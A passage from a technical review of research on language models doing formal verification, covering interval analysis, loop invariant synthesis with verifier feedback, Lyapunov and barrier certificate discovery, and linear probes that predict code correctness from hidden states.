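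For a loop that runs a billion times, this could take a billion rounds, so analysers use a shortcut called widening, which replaces an upper limit with infinity as soon as it grows. The interval then goes from [0, 0] straight to [0, ∞), and no further pass can enlarge it. The result is still true, but it shows only that a is at least 6 at the end. Intervals also can't express some properties. For the program that keeps adding 7, they give x ≥ 3, which doesn't rule out 700.

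Every operation in this method is simple, which makes it a good test of execution. Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, gave four models 22 C programs from SV-COMP. They rewrote the programs in a minimal language, numbered each location, and asked for every variable's interval at every location. The prompts taught one of two strategies:

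- **Compositional:** the model goes through the program statement by statement and repeats each loop body until the intervals stop changing.
- **Equations:** the model first writes one equation per location. For the start of the loop body above, the equation combines the interval before the loop with the interval after a pass and keeps only values below 6. The model then solves the equations using a worklist, a list of locations whose intervals may still change.

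The second strategy separates identifying what to compute from computing it. UAutomizer checked whether the intervals at each location were sound, meaning they included every value the variables could take there. The programs have 279 locations in total. In the table, a location counts as unsound if the model never gave a final answer for it.

| Model | Correct equations | Sound locations, equations | Sound locations, compositional |
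|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 279 | 221 | 243 |
| GPT-4o | 275 | 136 | 234 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 271 | 180 | 172 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 224 | 87 | 192 |

GPT-4o wrote nearly every equation correctly but reached sound intervals at fewer than half of the locations. Much of the shortfall came from programs for which it gave no final answer. The models often kept putting finished locations back on the worklist and never stopped, which left GPT-4o without an answer for 5 programs and QwQ without one for 11.

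These results fit the execution explanation, but they come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Soundness is also a lenient standard, because the interval from −∞ to ∞ is sound at every point in a program but does not help prove anything.

Mitchell and colleagues describe three recurring errors. Models left out operations, as when GPT-4o stopped widening after many rounds. They applied operations in the wrong order, especially in long programs. They also sometimes skipped ahead to a final interval that their written steps could not have produced.

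Two models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, also tried four of the programs, including one with six nested loops and 33 locations. For that program, o1 wrote 31 correct equations but reached sound intervals at only 8 locations. DeepSeek-R1 reached sound intervals at 31 locations with the equations and at 8 with the compositional strategy. Since the model and program were the same, the difference between DeepSeek-R1's two results came from the procedure in the prompt or from chance.

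### Understanding the rules and carrying them out

Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two abilities more directly in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, by how much memory a machine needs to recognise them. At the lowest level the machine needs a fixed amount of memory, and at the highest it needs an unlimited tape. The benchmark has 115 tasks. In a typical task, the model traces a machine by hand and reports the number of steps, the final state and the number of marks on the tape.

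The researchers tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that an ordinary program solves in under a millisecond each. OpenAI's o3 did best, getting every part of the answer right on 27.8% of the tasks, and GPT-5 did so on 20.0%.

To find out why the models failed, Dong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 rate seven models' wrong answers from 1 to 5. Every model scored lower on applying the machine's rules (averages of 2.96 to 3.98) than on understanding the terminology (3.65 to 4.38). The researchers conclude that models understand the rules but fail to carry them out, for example because they lose track of the machine's current state or of how many symbols they still have to match.

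The ratings are weak evidence for this. The two scores differed by 0.16 to 0.88 points, and the judge had fully solved only 12.5% of the tasks. Since all the rated answers were wrong, most of them would contain a misapplied rule whatever the cause. At least one task is also poorly defined. Its published example has two different rules for the same state and symbol, and the grading program chooses between them using context that isn't explained in the question, so a model could follow the printed rules and still fail.

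Repeated attempts provide better evidence. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 12.5% of the tasks per attempt, but at least one of 32 attempts was fully correct on 39.1% of them. It would rarely have got several numbers right at once without understanding those tasks, so many of its failures were probably slips.

It is less clear how far this applies to invariants. Tracing a machine means following one run through many steps, whereas a good invariant removes the need to follow any run to the end. Such slips should matter more when a model checks or justifies an invariant than when it first proposes one.

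### Finding the faulty step in a proof

A counterexample shows that an invariant fails but not where the reasoning behind it went wrong. GPT-4o repaired only 16% of wrong invariants when given a counterexample. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* presents LORIS, a tool that has the model write a proof and then searches it for the faulty step.

In the paper's main example, a starts at 0 and j counts from 1 up to a positive number m. Each pass either adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it, and the program text doesn't determine which. The claim is that a ends between −m and m. The model proposed that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, that j ≥ 1, and that m > 0. These statements are true and inductive, but too weak to prove the claim. For example, they allow j to be m + 5 when the loop stops, and a could then be m + 4.

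LORIS handles the failure in five steps:

1. The verifier Frama-C checks each condition separately. LORIS picks one that failed, looking first at the start condition, then at preservation, then at exit. In this case only the exit condition fails.
2. The model writes a step-by-step proof of the failed condition. Its proof correctly notes that j > m when the loop stops, but then replaces j with m + 1.
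3. A separate session of the model translates each step into a logical implication. The faulty step becomes "j > m implies j = m + 1".
4. The solver Z3 checks each implication, and also checks that its assumptions follow from what came before. It refutes this one, since j could be m + 2.
5. LORIS sends the invalid step back to the model with an explanation. The model adds "j ≤ m + 1", which completes the invariant.

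Less specific feedback helped less on the same example. When told only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced its statement about a with the claim itself, "−m ≤ a ≤ m". This fails preservation in the same way as "x ≠ 700", because a pass through the loop can take a from m to m + 1.

LORIS ran five times on each of 460 C programs, each with one loop over numbers. With GPT-4.1, it solved 445 of the programs in at least one run. The success rate of 93.1% is the share of all 2,300 runs that succeeded, so a program solved in only one run counts fully towards the 445 but as only one success in five runs towards the rate.

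| Model | Programs solved (of 460) | Successful runs (of 2,300) | On the first attempt | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 445 | 2,141 | 1,259 | 882 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 439 | 2,095 | 1,028 | 1,067 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 443 | 2,067 | 1,089 | 978 |
| o4-mini | 435 | 2,052 | 700 | 1,352 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 431 | 1,884 | 722 | 1,162 |

The models differ much more on the first attempt than after feedback. GPT-4.1 solved 140 of its 445 programs only after feedback, having failed on the first attempt in all five runs.

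It is harder to tell how much of this improvement comes from finding the faulty step. LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, which return counterexamples, solved 414 and 409 programs with GPT-4.1, but they differ from LORIS in other ways. The developers did not test a version of LORIS that returned only counterexamples, or one that simply tried again.

The prompts also differ, since the first includes the instruction "Don't explain", while the feedback prompt includes instructions to analyse the error and think carefully about the problem again. Some of the gain on later attempts may therefore come from letting the model reason at all. Allowing reasoning was enough to more than triple Gemma's first-attempt success on Dafny programs.

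The translation into logic is not always reliable. LORIS's developers checked 108 translated steps from ten runs by hand and found 90 faithful. In some of the others, the model had translated the assignment "x = x + 1" as an equation, which no number satisfies. The model can then get feedback about an error it didn't make.

### Failures that remained after the feedback

A few of LORIS's remaining failures came from the tools or from programs whose claims cannot be proved. The developers identified two main causes for the rest.

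The first is a missing fact about the program as a whole. In one example, x, y, w and z start at 0, and each pass adds 1 to w and 10 to z. One branch adds 1 to x and 100 to y, and another can add 1 to both x and y. A third flips the sign of y, but only if y > 10w and z ≥ 100x. The claim is that x < 4 or y > 2.

The third branch can never run. Because z always equals 10w, the branch's conditions require y > z and z ≥ 100x, and therefore y > 100x. But y starts at 0 and never grows more than 100 times as much as x, so y ≤ 100x. Since the branch never runs, y can never become negative, and the claim is easy to prove.

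GPT-4.1 treated the unreachable branch as reachable and wrote invariants that allowed y to be negative. After feedback, it tried to correct the details of those invariants without checking whether y could be negative. Verifying individual steps doesn't help much here, because the steps may follow correctly from a misunderstanding of the program.

The second cause is that the model weakens an invariant that it should strengthen. One program has a variable, flag, that never changes. If flag is set, k stays at 0 while j changes. Otherwise, j always equals 2k + 2. The model proposed "j = 2k + 2 or k = 0", which is true but not inductive. A state where flag is set, k is 1 and j is 4 satisfies the proposal, but a pass through the loop changes j and leaves k at 1, which violates it.

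The program never reaches such a state, and the invariant has to mention flag to exclude it: "flag is set and k = 0, or flag is not set and j = 2k + 2". The feedback had located a real gap in the proof, but the model either deleted the proposal or weakened it to "j − 2k − 2 is divisible by 4", which doesn't prove the claim.

In both failures, the model had not found the fact the proof needed or had not recognised what kind of change would help, rather than slipping while carrying out a known method. Another result supports this reading. When LORIS also collected the valid clauses from successive attempts and joined them, as LaM4Inv does, GPT-4.1's success rate rose only from 93.1% to 93.6%. The model had therefore already written all the right clauses in only a few of the remaining failures.

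### Working backwards from the claim

NeuroInv, the system of King and colleagues, gives the model a method to follow before any proposal fails. The model starts from the final claim and works backwards through the program using weakest preconditions. If the proposed invariant is x ≠ 700 and each pass through the loop adds 7 to x, the weakest precondition is x + 7 ≠ 700, or x ≠ 693. The loop preserves the invariant only if x ≠ 700 implies x ≠ 693. That implication fails when x is 693, so the proposal needs revision.

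The model answers these questions itself and can revise each loop's invariant up to five times. OpenJML then checks the result and returns counterexamples, for up to five rounds. King and colleagues tested each part on 150 Java programs and on 10 harder ones with 2 to 12 loops, running o4-mini five times on every program.

| Method | 150 programs | 10 harder programs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for invariants | 66.4% | 14% |
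| Working backwards, no verifier | 84.7% | 40% |
| Working backwards, then OpenJML's counterexamples | 99.5% | 62% |

Both a method and external feedback helped, although the model also got more attempts at each invariant in the middle row than in the first. This fits the execution explanation, since the model could use the method once the system had divided it into small tasks.

Some of the failures come from how the system organises those tasks. When the model worked backwards without the verifier, it never solved five of the 150 programs. In all five, the invariant failed the start condition. The procedure reaches the start of the program last, and it could not go back and change an invariant it had already settled, even though the model's final check detected the problem.

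On the harder programs, 94% of NeuroInv's failures occurred because the model used up its revisions before OpenJML had checked anything. Only the model's own checks had found those invariants inadequate. Some may have been correct, in which case the error was in the model's checking rather than in the invariants it proposed.

### Leaving simple parts to a machine

VerIbMC, the system presented in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model only when simpler methods fail. The verifier ESBMC first tries to prove the program on its own. The system then generates every comparison between two variables, or between a variable and a constant from the loop, and keeps those that ESBMC proves inductive. If these are not enough to prove the program, a language model proposes the remaining invariants.

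The researchers ran five openly available models with several kinds of prompt on 499 problems and recorded which phase was needed to solve each one.

| Phase | Problems |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 114 |
| Generated comparisons, without a model | 75 |
| At least one invariant from a model | 248 |
| Not solved by any model or prompt | 62 |

Of the 437 solved problems, 189 needed no language model, so a study that credited the model with all 437 would greatly overstate the model's ability.

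The symbolic parts helped weak models most. Llama-3.1-8B solved 307 problems without them and 342 with them. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B solved 428 without them and 431 with them, but repeated runs of the full system differed by at least that much. The larger model could apparently write the simple comparisons itself.

VerIbMC can also repair a proposal without returning it to the model. In one example, x starts at 1 and y has an unknown value. While x is at most 10, each pass sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The claim is that y < 10 when the loop ends. A model may propose "y = 0 and (x = 1 or x + y = 11)". The first part fails at the start because y could be anything, but the second is inductive, so VerIbMC discards the first and keeps the second. When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so x + y must be 11 and y is at most 0.

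Unlike King and colleagues, Pirzada and colleagues found that adding counterexamples to the prompt didn't help and often made results worse, particularly for small models. They suggest that the longer prompt distracts the model from more useful information. Their prompts already list which clauses ESBMC has proved and which it has refuted, so a counterexample adds less than it would without that list. Feedback can help when it is specific and new, as the compiler's messages were for LLM2Cert's Lean proofs.

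More elaborate reasoning prompts did not help either. Pirzada and colleagues tried a version in which the model compares four styles of derivation and continues with the two most promising. This version solved fewer problems in nine of ten comparisons, and Llama-3.1-8B's total fell from 342 to 285. In the *Quokka* experiments, GPT-5.2 also wrote fewer verified invariants when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A prescribed procedure gives a model more steps to carry out and leaves less time or output for further proposals.

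### Models trained to reason

Some models learn during training to reason at length before answering, so they don't depend on such a prompt. *Loop Invariant Generation* combined three of OpenAI's early reasoning models with Z3, and all three solved every problem in Code2Inv, a set of 133 small C programs. The largest, o1, solved each on its first proposal. The smaller o1-mini solved 128 on the first proposal and 5 on the second, while o3-mini solved 95 on the first, 28 on the second, 8 on the third and 2 on the fourth. The earlier LEMUR system had solved 107 with GPT-4. The difference suggests that reasoning before answering prevents many of the errors that feedback would otherwise have to repair.

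In one published example, a counterexample helped a model repair its invariant. The model first proposed sn = i − 1 for a loop that runs while i ≤ size. Z3 found a state that satisfied this invariant but violated the claim being proved, with i = 0, size = −2 and sn = −1. The model then added i ≥ 1 and i ≤ size + 1, which exclude that state.

The two additions together imply that size is at least 0, so the new invariant can hold at the start only if the program rules out negative sizes. The paper also prints the negations of all three conditions in a single query, which would return "sat" only if one set of values broke every condition at once, so a wrong invariant could pass. The accompanying text describes three separate checks, which would be correct, and the perfect score depends on the checks having been run separately.

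Other results for reasoning models are less impressive. On the 460 programs used for LORIS, which include programs from Code2Inv, o4-mini succeeded on the first attempt in 700 of 2,300 runs, far fewer than GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. On King and colleagues' Java programs, a plain request to o4-mini worked 66.4% of the time. The models, prompts and checkers all differ between these studies, so we can't tell which of them explains the gap.

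### Whether the written steps caused the answer

In LORIS, the model writes a proof only after its invariant has failed, and the first prompt tells it not to explain anything. LORIS's developers call this proof the model's thinking process, but the model writes it to defend an answer it has already given. The proof may contain the same misunderstanding that led to the answer or a different one, so researchers can't reliably tell from it why the invariant failed.

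LORIS can help in either case. If the invariant fails a condition, no valid proof of that condition exists, so any proof the model writes must contain a gap. The gap often shows which fact is missing. For example, the step "j > m implies j = m + 1" is wrong because nothing limits j from above, and the invariant needed that limit. The gap would show this even if the model had left out the limit for an unrelated reason, such as having seen similar invariants without one. A successful repair is therefore evidence that the feedback was useful, but not that the faulty step produced the first answer.

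The LORIS paper illustrates the difference with a later example, a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers using one loop inside another. Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed that c is never negative in the inner loop, but Frama-C could not prove that this held when the loop began. The model's proof relied on c being 0 at the start of the program, although c has a new value by the time the inner loop begins. After feedback, the model added that a and b are never negative, and the verification succeeded. The mistake about c may explain why the model first left out those facts, but the model could also have overlooked them and made the mistake later, while justifying its answer.

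The interval experiments bear more directly on the question, because the model writes its steps before the answer. For one program with 17 locations, DeepSeek-R1 wrote only 14 correct equations but gave sound intervals at every location. It may have taken some of the intervals from the program text instead of from its equations. But a wrong equation can also lead to a sound interval, for example if it omits a restriction and so allows too many values.

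The skipped steps are stronger evidence that the written procedure didn't determine the answer. Widening should give [0, ∞) at the top of the loop that counts to 6. If a model writes that it will apply widening and then gives [0, 6], its answer is more precise than the steps it described could produce, and it probably took the upper limit from the loop's test.

Asking a model for text that the system never uses may still improve its answer. VerIbMC's more elaborate prompt asks the model to rank the four styles of derivation, but the system does not use the ranking and relies on ESBMC's results instead. Pirzada and colleagues kept the request because they found that proposals were more coherent and more often inductive with it.

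Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters*, a later version of the interval study, note that little is known about how models reason about programs when verifying them. Researchers could learn more by changing a written step and having the model continue from there. Suppose a model has written correct equations for the loop that counts to 6, and a researcher changes each 6 to a 9. If the model then concludes that a ends at 9, it is using the equations, but if it still answers 6, it is getting the answer from somewhere else. None of these studies made such a change, so their records of faulty steps show where a written argument fails, but not yet why the model gave its answer.

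## Certificates for dynamical systems: the right form and the right numbers

Writing a Lyapunov function or a barrier certificate means choosing its form and its coefficients. The form is the set of terms that appear in it, such as x², xy or a cosine, and the coefficients are the numbers that multiply those terms. Loop invariants have both parts too, as the wrong answer "x mod 7 = 5" shows, but a certificate usually contains more numbers, and they have to balance each other. When a checker rejects a certificate, the rejection doesn't show whether the form or the coefficients were wrong.

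### One wrong number or one missing term

In the system dx/dt = −x + 4y, dy/dt = −y, both variables return to 0, but a positive y pushes x up for a while. A natural first guess for a certificate is the squared distance from the equilibrium, V = x² + y². It fails because its rate of change, −2x² + 8xy − 2y², equals +4 at x = y = 1. The guess has the right form but the wrong coefficient on y². Changing that coefficient to 5 gives V = x² + 5y², whose rate of change is −2(x − 2y)² − 2y², which is never positive.

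That number can be calculated. For V = x² + cy², the rate of change is −2x² + 8xy − 2cy², so each point (x, y) sets a minimum for c. The point (1, 1) requires c to be at least 3, and the point (2, 1) requires at least 4. No point requires more, so every c from 4 upwards works. With several unknown coefficients, each point still gives a linear inequality, and standard optimisation programs solve large sets of them quickly.

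Two similar systems can need different certificates. If the 4 in this system were a 1, x² + y² would work. A model that always proposed x² + y² would succeed on that system and fail on this one, although they differ by a single digit.

If a Lyapunov function is missing a necessary term, no choice of coefficients can make it valid. *Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) proves that no sum of separate polynomials in x and in y is a Lyapunov function for the system dx/dt = 2y², dy/dt = −10y. If V contains 10x² and some terms in y, the 10x² adds 40xy² to V's rate of change. For any nonzero y, this grows without limit as x grows, and terms in y alone can't offset it. Adding 2xy² to V contributes −40xy², which cancels it. The paper's model, a transformer, found V = 10x² + 2xy² + 3y⁴ + 6y². The ratio of 10 to 2 must be exact, because any other ratio leaves a multiple of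 xy² in the rate of change.

Choosing the form is harder than finding the numbers because the number of possible combinations of terms grows quickly. In *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery*, Mitrai and Tang (2026) search for the form and the numbers together without a language model. They represent a function as a tree of operations, with a yes-or-no choice for each operation at each position, and had to develop a special algorithm to make the search practical.

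### Leaving the numbers to an optimiser

SLyM, which Fu and colleagues presented in November 2026, uses separate programs to choose a Lyapunov function's terms and their coefficients. A language model reads the dynamical system's equations and proposes up to 50 sets of terms, each with at most ten terms and no coefficients. An optimiser then fits the coefficients by minimising violations of the Lyapunov conditions at up to 2,000 sampled points. If every proposal fails, a local search adds, removes or swaps one term at a time and refits the coefficients after each change.

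The sampled points don't cover the whole region, so a fitted function still has to pass a separate validation, which combines SMT and interval checks with dense sampling and a numerical search for violations. This validation is therefore weaker than a full proof.

The language model is Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues first trained it on 30,000 systems with known Lyapunov functions, after removing the functions' coefficients. They then trained it on 820 pairs, each consisting of a system on which the model's proposals had failed and a set of terms that the local search had found for it.

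SLyM was tested on 109 systems from the control literature and 600 generated ones, with a limit of 300 seconds per system for each method. The first three methods in the table train a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function. The next two use sum-of-squares programming, which fixes the form of a polynomial in advance and searches for coefficients that make it a sum of squares, and therefore never negative.

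| Method | Generated systems accepted (of 600) | Published systems accepted (of 109) |
|---|---|---|
| ANLC | 77 | 63 |
| FOSSIL | 72 | 50 |
| LyZNet | 28 | 44 |
| findlyap | 92 | 51 |
| SOSTOOLS | 174 | 68 |
| Transformer of Alfarano and colleagues | 141 | 41 |
| SLyM | 326 | 92 |

The sum-of-squares tools support only polynomial systems, which make up 400 of the 600. SOSTOOLS succeeded on 174 of those and SLyM on 218, a much smaller gap than the one between their totals.

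To isolate the effect of the numbers, which the comparison between methods doesn't do, Fu and colleagues compared models that wrote a complete function with models that supplied only the terms. Each version below had 50 attempts, and none used the local search.

| Model | Generated, complete function | Generated, terms only | Published, complete function | Published, terms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
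| Qwen3.5-2B, untrained | 64 | 126 | 47 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on known examples | 153 | 297 | 73 | 85 |
| Transformer of Alfarano and colleagues | 141 | 263 | 41 | 59 |

The transformer gives the cleanest comparison, because the researchers kept the terms it had written and refitted only the coefficients. This solved another 122 of the 600 generated systems, so in at least that many cases the transformer had written a usable set of terms with unusable coefficients. The two Qwen versions differ in more than the coefficients, since one had to write a longer answer and, in the trained case, had learned from different targets.

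A usable set of terms is also an easier standard to meet than the right form. The optimiser can shrink an unnecessary term almost to zero or reverse its sign, so the accepted function may look very different from the one the model wrote.

On the generated systems, form matters about as much as numbers. Fitting the coefficients raised the untrained model's count from 64 to 126, and training alone raised it to 153. Doing both raised it to 297, close to what multiplying the two improvements would give. We would expect this if a proposal needs both the right terms and the right numbers, and training mainly supplies the terms while fitting mainly supplies the numbers.

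On the published systems, finding the right numbers was a larger problem than finding the right form. Once the optimiser supplied the numbers, the untrained model succeeded on 78 of 109 systems, and training added only 7 more. Fu and colleagues could exclude these systems only from their own training data, so the untrained model may have learned the usual terms from textbooks. But remembering the exact equations seems unimportant. When the researchers reordered the variables, SLyM succeeded on 91 systems, the same number as in a matched run without the change. When they also rescaled the variables, it succeeded on 90.

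SLyM left 274 of the generated systems without an accepted function. Some of these systems may be unstable and so have no suitable function. All 274 belong to three families defined by Alfarano and colleagues, whose own versions of the families consist of random systems that nobody had shown to be stable. The result also comes from small models, and larger ones may handle numbers better. In the LLM2Cert experiments, gpt-5.6-sol wrote its own coefficients, and 63 of 105 systems needed only one proposal.

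### Letting the model correct its own numbers

In BarrierBench, the language model instead writes the whole certificate and revises it after each failure. Taheri and colleagues assembled 100 linear and nonlinear systems with one to eight variables. For 68 of them, the model also has to design a controller, a rule that sets the system's inputs according to its state.

Before the first proposal, the framework looks for a solved system with similar features and shows its certificate to the model as an example, with a warning not to copy it. If the proposal fails, the model may change only the coefficients for the first two revisions. For the next two, it may also change the terms, but not the polynomial degree. If these fail, a new round starts with a new form.

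| Model | Solved with one prompt | Solved with the full framework |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 46 |

Of the 90 systems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved, 63 needed no revision within their round, 14 needed new coefficients and 13 succeeded only once the model could change terms. These figures may understate how often only the coefficients were wrong. The model had to choose new coefficients itself and had only two tries before it could change the terms, so a failed proposal with usable terms could easily stay a failure. Running an optimiser on the rejected proposals would give a better count.

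The framework solved 49 systems on its first attempt, while a single prompt without examples solved 41. Taheri and colleagues conclude from this that the retrieved examples help, though random variation could explain some of the difference. The framework solved another 41 systems on later attempts. The single-prompt baseline had only one attempt, so these later successes may be due as much to the extra attempts as to the feedback.

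Many of the systems are also easier than their number of variables suggests. For example, one published solution is for a linear system with four variables. Measured from the equilibrium, the first two follow da/dt = −a and db/dt = a − b, which is the system at the start of this section with the variables swapped and a 1 in place of the 4. The other two shrink on their own and don't affect the rest. The framework's certificate is the sum of the variables' squared distances from the equilibrium, minus 25, so the simplest guess about form works, with the same weight on every squared term.

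A controller can make a certificate even easier to find, because it lets the model change the system. In another published example, the equations contain −0.95 sin x₁, and the model's controller adds 0.8 sin x₁, which cancels most of that term. The controller also pulls every variable strongly towards 0. The certificate is again a sum of squares, this time minus 4. Any number from 0.09 to just under 6.25 would have worked in place of the 4, so a model hardly needs to calculate to choose one.

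Cao and colleagues later kept only 32 of the 100 systems as distinct core systems. They dropped the others mainly because controllers cancelled the nonlinear terms or extra variables added nothing new. The 90% success rate therefore covers many problems that test much the same ability.

The ten systems that Taheri and colleagues left unsolved are strongly nonlinear and include combinations of trigonometric and exponential terms. In some cases the model found no function that met the conditions, and in others the solvers timed out. At least eight of the ten have certificates, which LLM2Cert later verified using a newer model and a different checker. Taheri and colleagues do not give separate success rates for linear and nonlinear systems, or for systems with and without controllers.

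### Transformers with known training data

Alfarano and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on only generated systems and their Lyapunov functions, so the training data are fully known. The models can do only one task, which is to take a system's equations as a sequence of symbols and output a function without intermediate reasoning.

Training needs many solved examples, and no general method solves a given system. The researchers therefore generated most examples backwards, starting with the answer. Suppose the answer is V = x² + 5y². Its slopes in the two directions are 2x and 10y, so the motion dx/dt = −2x, dy/dt = −10y runs downhill. We can then add a motion along V's level curves, such as 10y in the x direction and −2x in the y direction, which leaves V unchanged. The result is the system

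dx/dt = −2x + 10y, dy/dt = −2x − 10y,

for which V falls at the rate 4x² + 100y². The actual generator multiplies both motions by random functions, which gives a much wider variety of systems, and then expands and simplifies the equations.

Without precautions, a model could learn to undo this construction instead of solving the problem. One version would leave the length of V's gradient visible in the equations, and a model could use it to recover V. Alfarano and colleagues changed the construction to remove that clue.

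Forward generation starts with a random polynomial system and keeps it only if a sum-of-squares solver finds a suitable function. This works only for small systems and is slow. Producing 100,000 examples took 4,620 processor-hours, compared with 210 for a million backward polynomial examples. A second forward set contains 300,000 systems with a weaker kind of function, which may be zero away from the equilibrium. The researchers call these barrier functions, but they differ from the barrier certificates described earlier, so they appear as "weak functions" in the tables below.

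The first table gives the percentage of systems for which at least one of 50 guesses passed the check. The bold diagonal entries are for new systems from the same generator as the training data.

| Training data | Backward polynomial systems | Forward systems, Lyapunov functions | Forward systems, weak functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward polynomial | **100** | 73 | 35 |
| Forward, Lyapunov functions | 10 | **88** | 28 |
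| Forward, weak functions | 15 | 93 | **98** |

The model trained on backward examples solved every new backward system but only 73% and 35% of the forward ones. A transformer of this size can solve most of those forward systems, since the model trained on weak functions solved 93% and 98% of them, so the difference must come mainly from the training data. The low scores of 10% and 15% are harder to interpret because the forward training sets are smaller and contain only systems with two or three equations, while half of the backward systems have four or five.

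Memorising answers shared between training and test systems explains little of the perfect score on backward systems. The generator usually made several systems for each Lyapunov function, so a test system could have the same answer as a training system, but the score was still 95% when the generator made only one system per function. Making several systems per function also improved performance on unfamiliar systems. With the total number of examples fixed, going from one to at most five systems per function raised accuracy on the forward Lyapunov set from 58% to 73%, although going to 100 lowered it to 68%. Seeing several systems with the same answer may help a model learn which parts of the equations determine that answer.

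Alfarano and colleagues argue that the model learned more than how to reverse the backward construction, and its 73% success rate on systems from a different generator also supports this. The result fits a model that recalls templates better than one that recalls particular systems.

### A few hundred examples among a million

The researchers then added small numbers of forward examples with weak functions to the million backward ones.

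| Examples added | Forward systems, Lyapunov functions | Forward systems, weak functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 35% |
| 30 | 75% | 61% |
| 300 | 83% | 89% |
| 3,000 | 85% | 93% |
| 30,000 | 89% | 95% |

With 300 examples, 0.03% of the training data, accuracy on weak functions rose from 35% to 89%. The examples may have shown the model what kind of answer these systems need, for example that the function can be zero away from the equilibrium. There were probably too few of them to teach it the necessary mathematics. Training a model on those 300 examples alone would help test this explanation.

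The choice of examples matters as well as their number. Adding 100 forward examples with Lyapunov functions raised accuracy on that kind of system from 73% to 82% but lowered accuracy on weak functions from 35% to 29%. The researchers also tested a smaller transformer on random polynomial systems that no solver had filtered. When weak-function examples made up 0.1% of the training data, it solved 9.2% of these systems, up from 2.3%. Even a perfect model would score below 100% on this test, because many random systems are unstable.

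These experiments are the most direct evidence so far that training data can make one model succeed on some instances and fail on others of similar difficulty. But Fu and colleagues found in their refitting experiment that the same kind of transformer had often written usable terms with the wrong coefficients, so a model that fails on an unfamiliar system may still have found the right form. Refitting the coefficients in the rejected answers on the forward test sets would show how much of the fall from 100% to 73% and 35% came from wrong coefficients.

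The percentages themselves don't carry over to general language models. A general model can reason at length before answering, use algebra it learned elsewhere and respond to a counterexample, whereas the transformers could do none of these. General models are also trained on many forms of writing about control theory, so their training data have no sharp boundary like the one between backward and forward examples.

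Given these experiments, a general model's high score on new systems from one generator may not extend to systems from another, even when the two sets look alike. If 300 examples in a million can change a result this much, the fact that a kind of problem is rare in a general model's training data is weak evidence that those examples had no effect.

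## Predicting correctness from a model's hidden states

The experiments so far evaluate models by their inputs and outputs. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record its hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. These may differ between instances the model will solve and those it will fail, or between its right and wrong answers. Most of this research uses ordinary programs, which tests can mark as right or wrong.

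### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 2,560 numbers. Researchers often study the last token's hidden state because the model can draw on all the preceding text when computing it.

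A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds the results to get a score. To train one, researchers run the model on many problems, record a hidden state for each, and label it by whether the model's answer was right. A procedure such as logistic regression then finds weights that give high scores to the hidden states labeled right, without changing the language model.

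The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The test problems must be new to the probe, because 2,560 weights can usually fit a few hundred labels perfectly, even random ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes two further safeguards, training the probe on shuffled labels and training it on random noise instead of hidden states. Both versions should have an AUC of about 0.5 if the procedure is sound.

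A higher score on new problems shows that the hidden states contain information associated with success, but not that the model uses it. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports a direct test of this with a probe for difficulty. Shifting a Qwen model's hidden states along the probe's direction changed the probe's difficulty estimates in later layers, but not how long the model reasoned.

Part of a model's hidden state can also determine its verdict without reliably predicting whether that verdict is right. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had models judge whether their own programs were correct, and looked for the part of the hidden state that determines the verdict. In some layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, copying six numbers from one run into another produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. Yet when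 the researchers changed the programming language, those numbers predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58.

### A signal before the model writes anything

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) placed the probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Qwen3-4B wrote one program for each of 444 programming contest tasks from LiveCodeBench, and 40% of the programs passed all their tests. The probe's average AUC was 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets.

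Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, so the probe might have been relying on length. To test this, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to predict each of the 2,560 numbers from prompt length, subtracted the prediction, and trained the probe on what remained. The AUC fell only to 0.842. Three more flexible models trained on length alone did no better than 0.657, so length explains little of the signal.

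But a probe can detect more than length from a prompt. It could do well by recognising tasks that any model of this size would fail. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, but Di Cicco does not compare the probe with those labels. The experiment also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, so some failures may be long programs that were cut off, and the probe may partly predict how long a solution has to be.

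Each alternative explanation calls for its own control.

| What the probe may read | Control | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Subtract its effect from the hidden states | Removes only straight-line effects |
| Topic or vocabulary | Compare with a classifier that sees only word frequencies | Such a classifier ignores word order |
| Familiarity | Test on problems newer than the model | New problems can resemble old ones |
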